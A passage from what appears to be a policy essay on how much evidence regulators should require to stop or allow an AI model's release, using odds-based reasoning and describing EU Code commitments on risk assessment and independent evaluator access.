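The harm each mistake would do can justify requiring less evidence to stop a release than to allow one. A regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a wrong delay should release a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are below 1 to 100. If the odds start at 1 to 200, even fairly weak evidence, such as a result three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, raises them to 3 to 200, which is enough to stop the release. If the odds start even, the developer needs evidence that cuts them by more than a factor of 100 before the model can be released.

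Even weak evidence of danger has to be informative. A test that flags dangerous and acceptable models equally often gives no reason for delay. Critics too should therefore have to state their claim and its rival, and show that an acceptable model would be less likely than a dangerous one to produce the alarming result.

The EU Code requires the developer to determine that a model's risks are acceptable before proceeding. A developer that can't do so can restrict who uses the model, add safeguards and then assess the risks again, rather than abandon the model. For harms too rare to test for, restricting use may be more realistic than collecting hundreds of thousands of harmless answers.

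If critics must instead show that a model is dangerous, they need the means to find evidence. The Code commits developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and not to hold back the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. Without such access, outsiders may be unable to produce evidence of danger, and a regulator could mistake the lack of evidence for evidence of safety.
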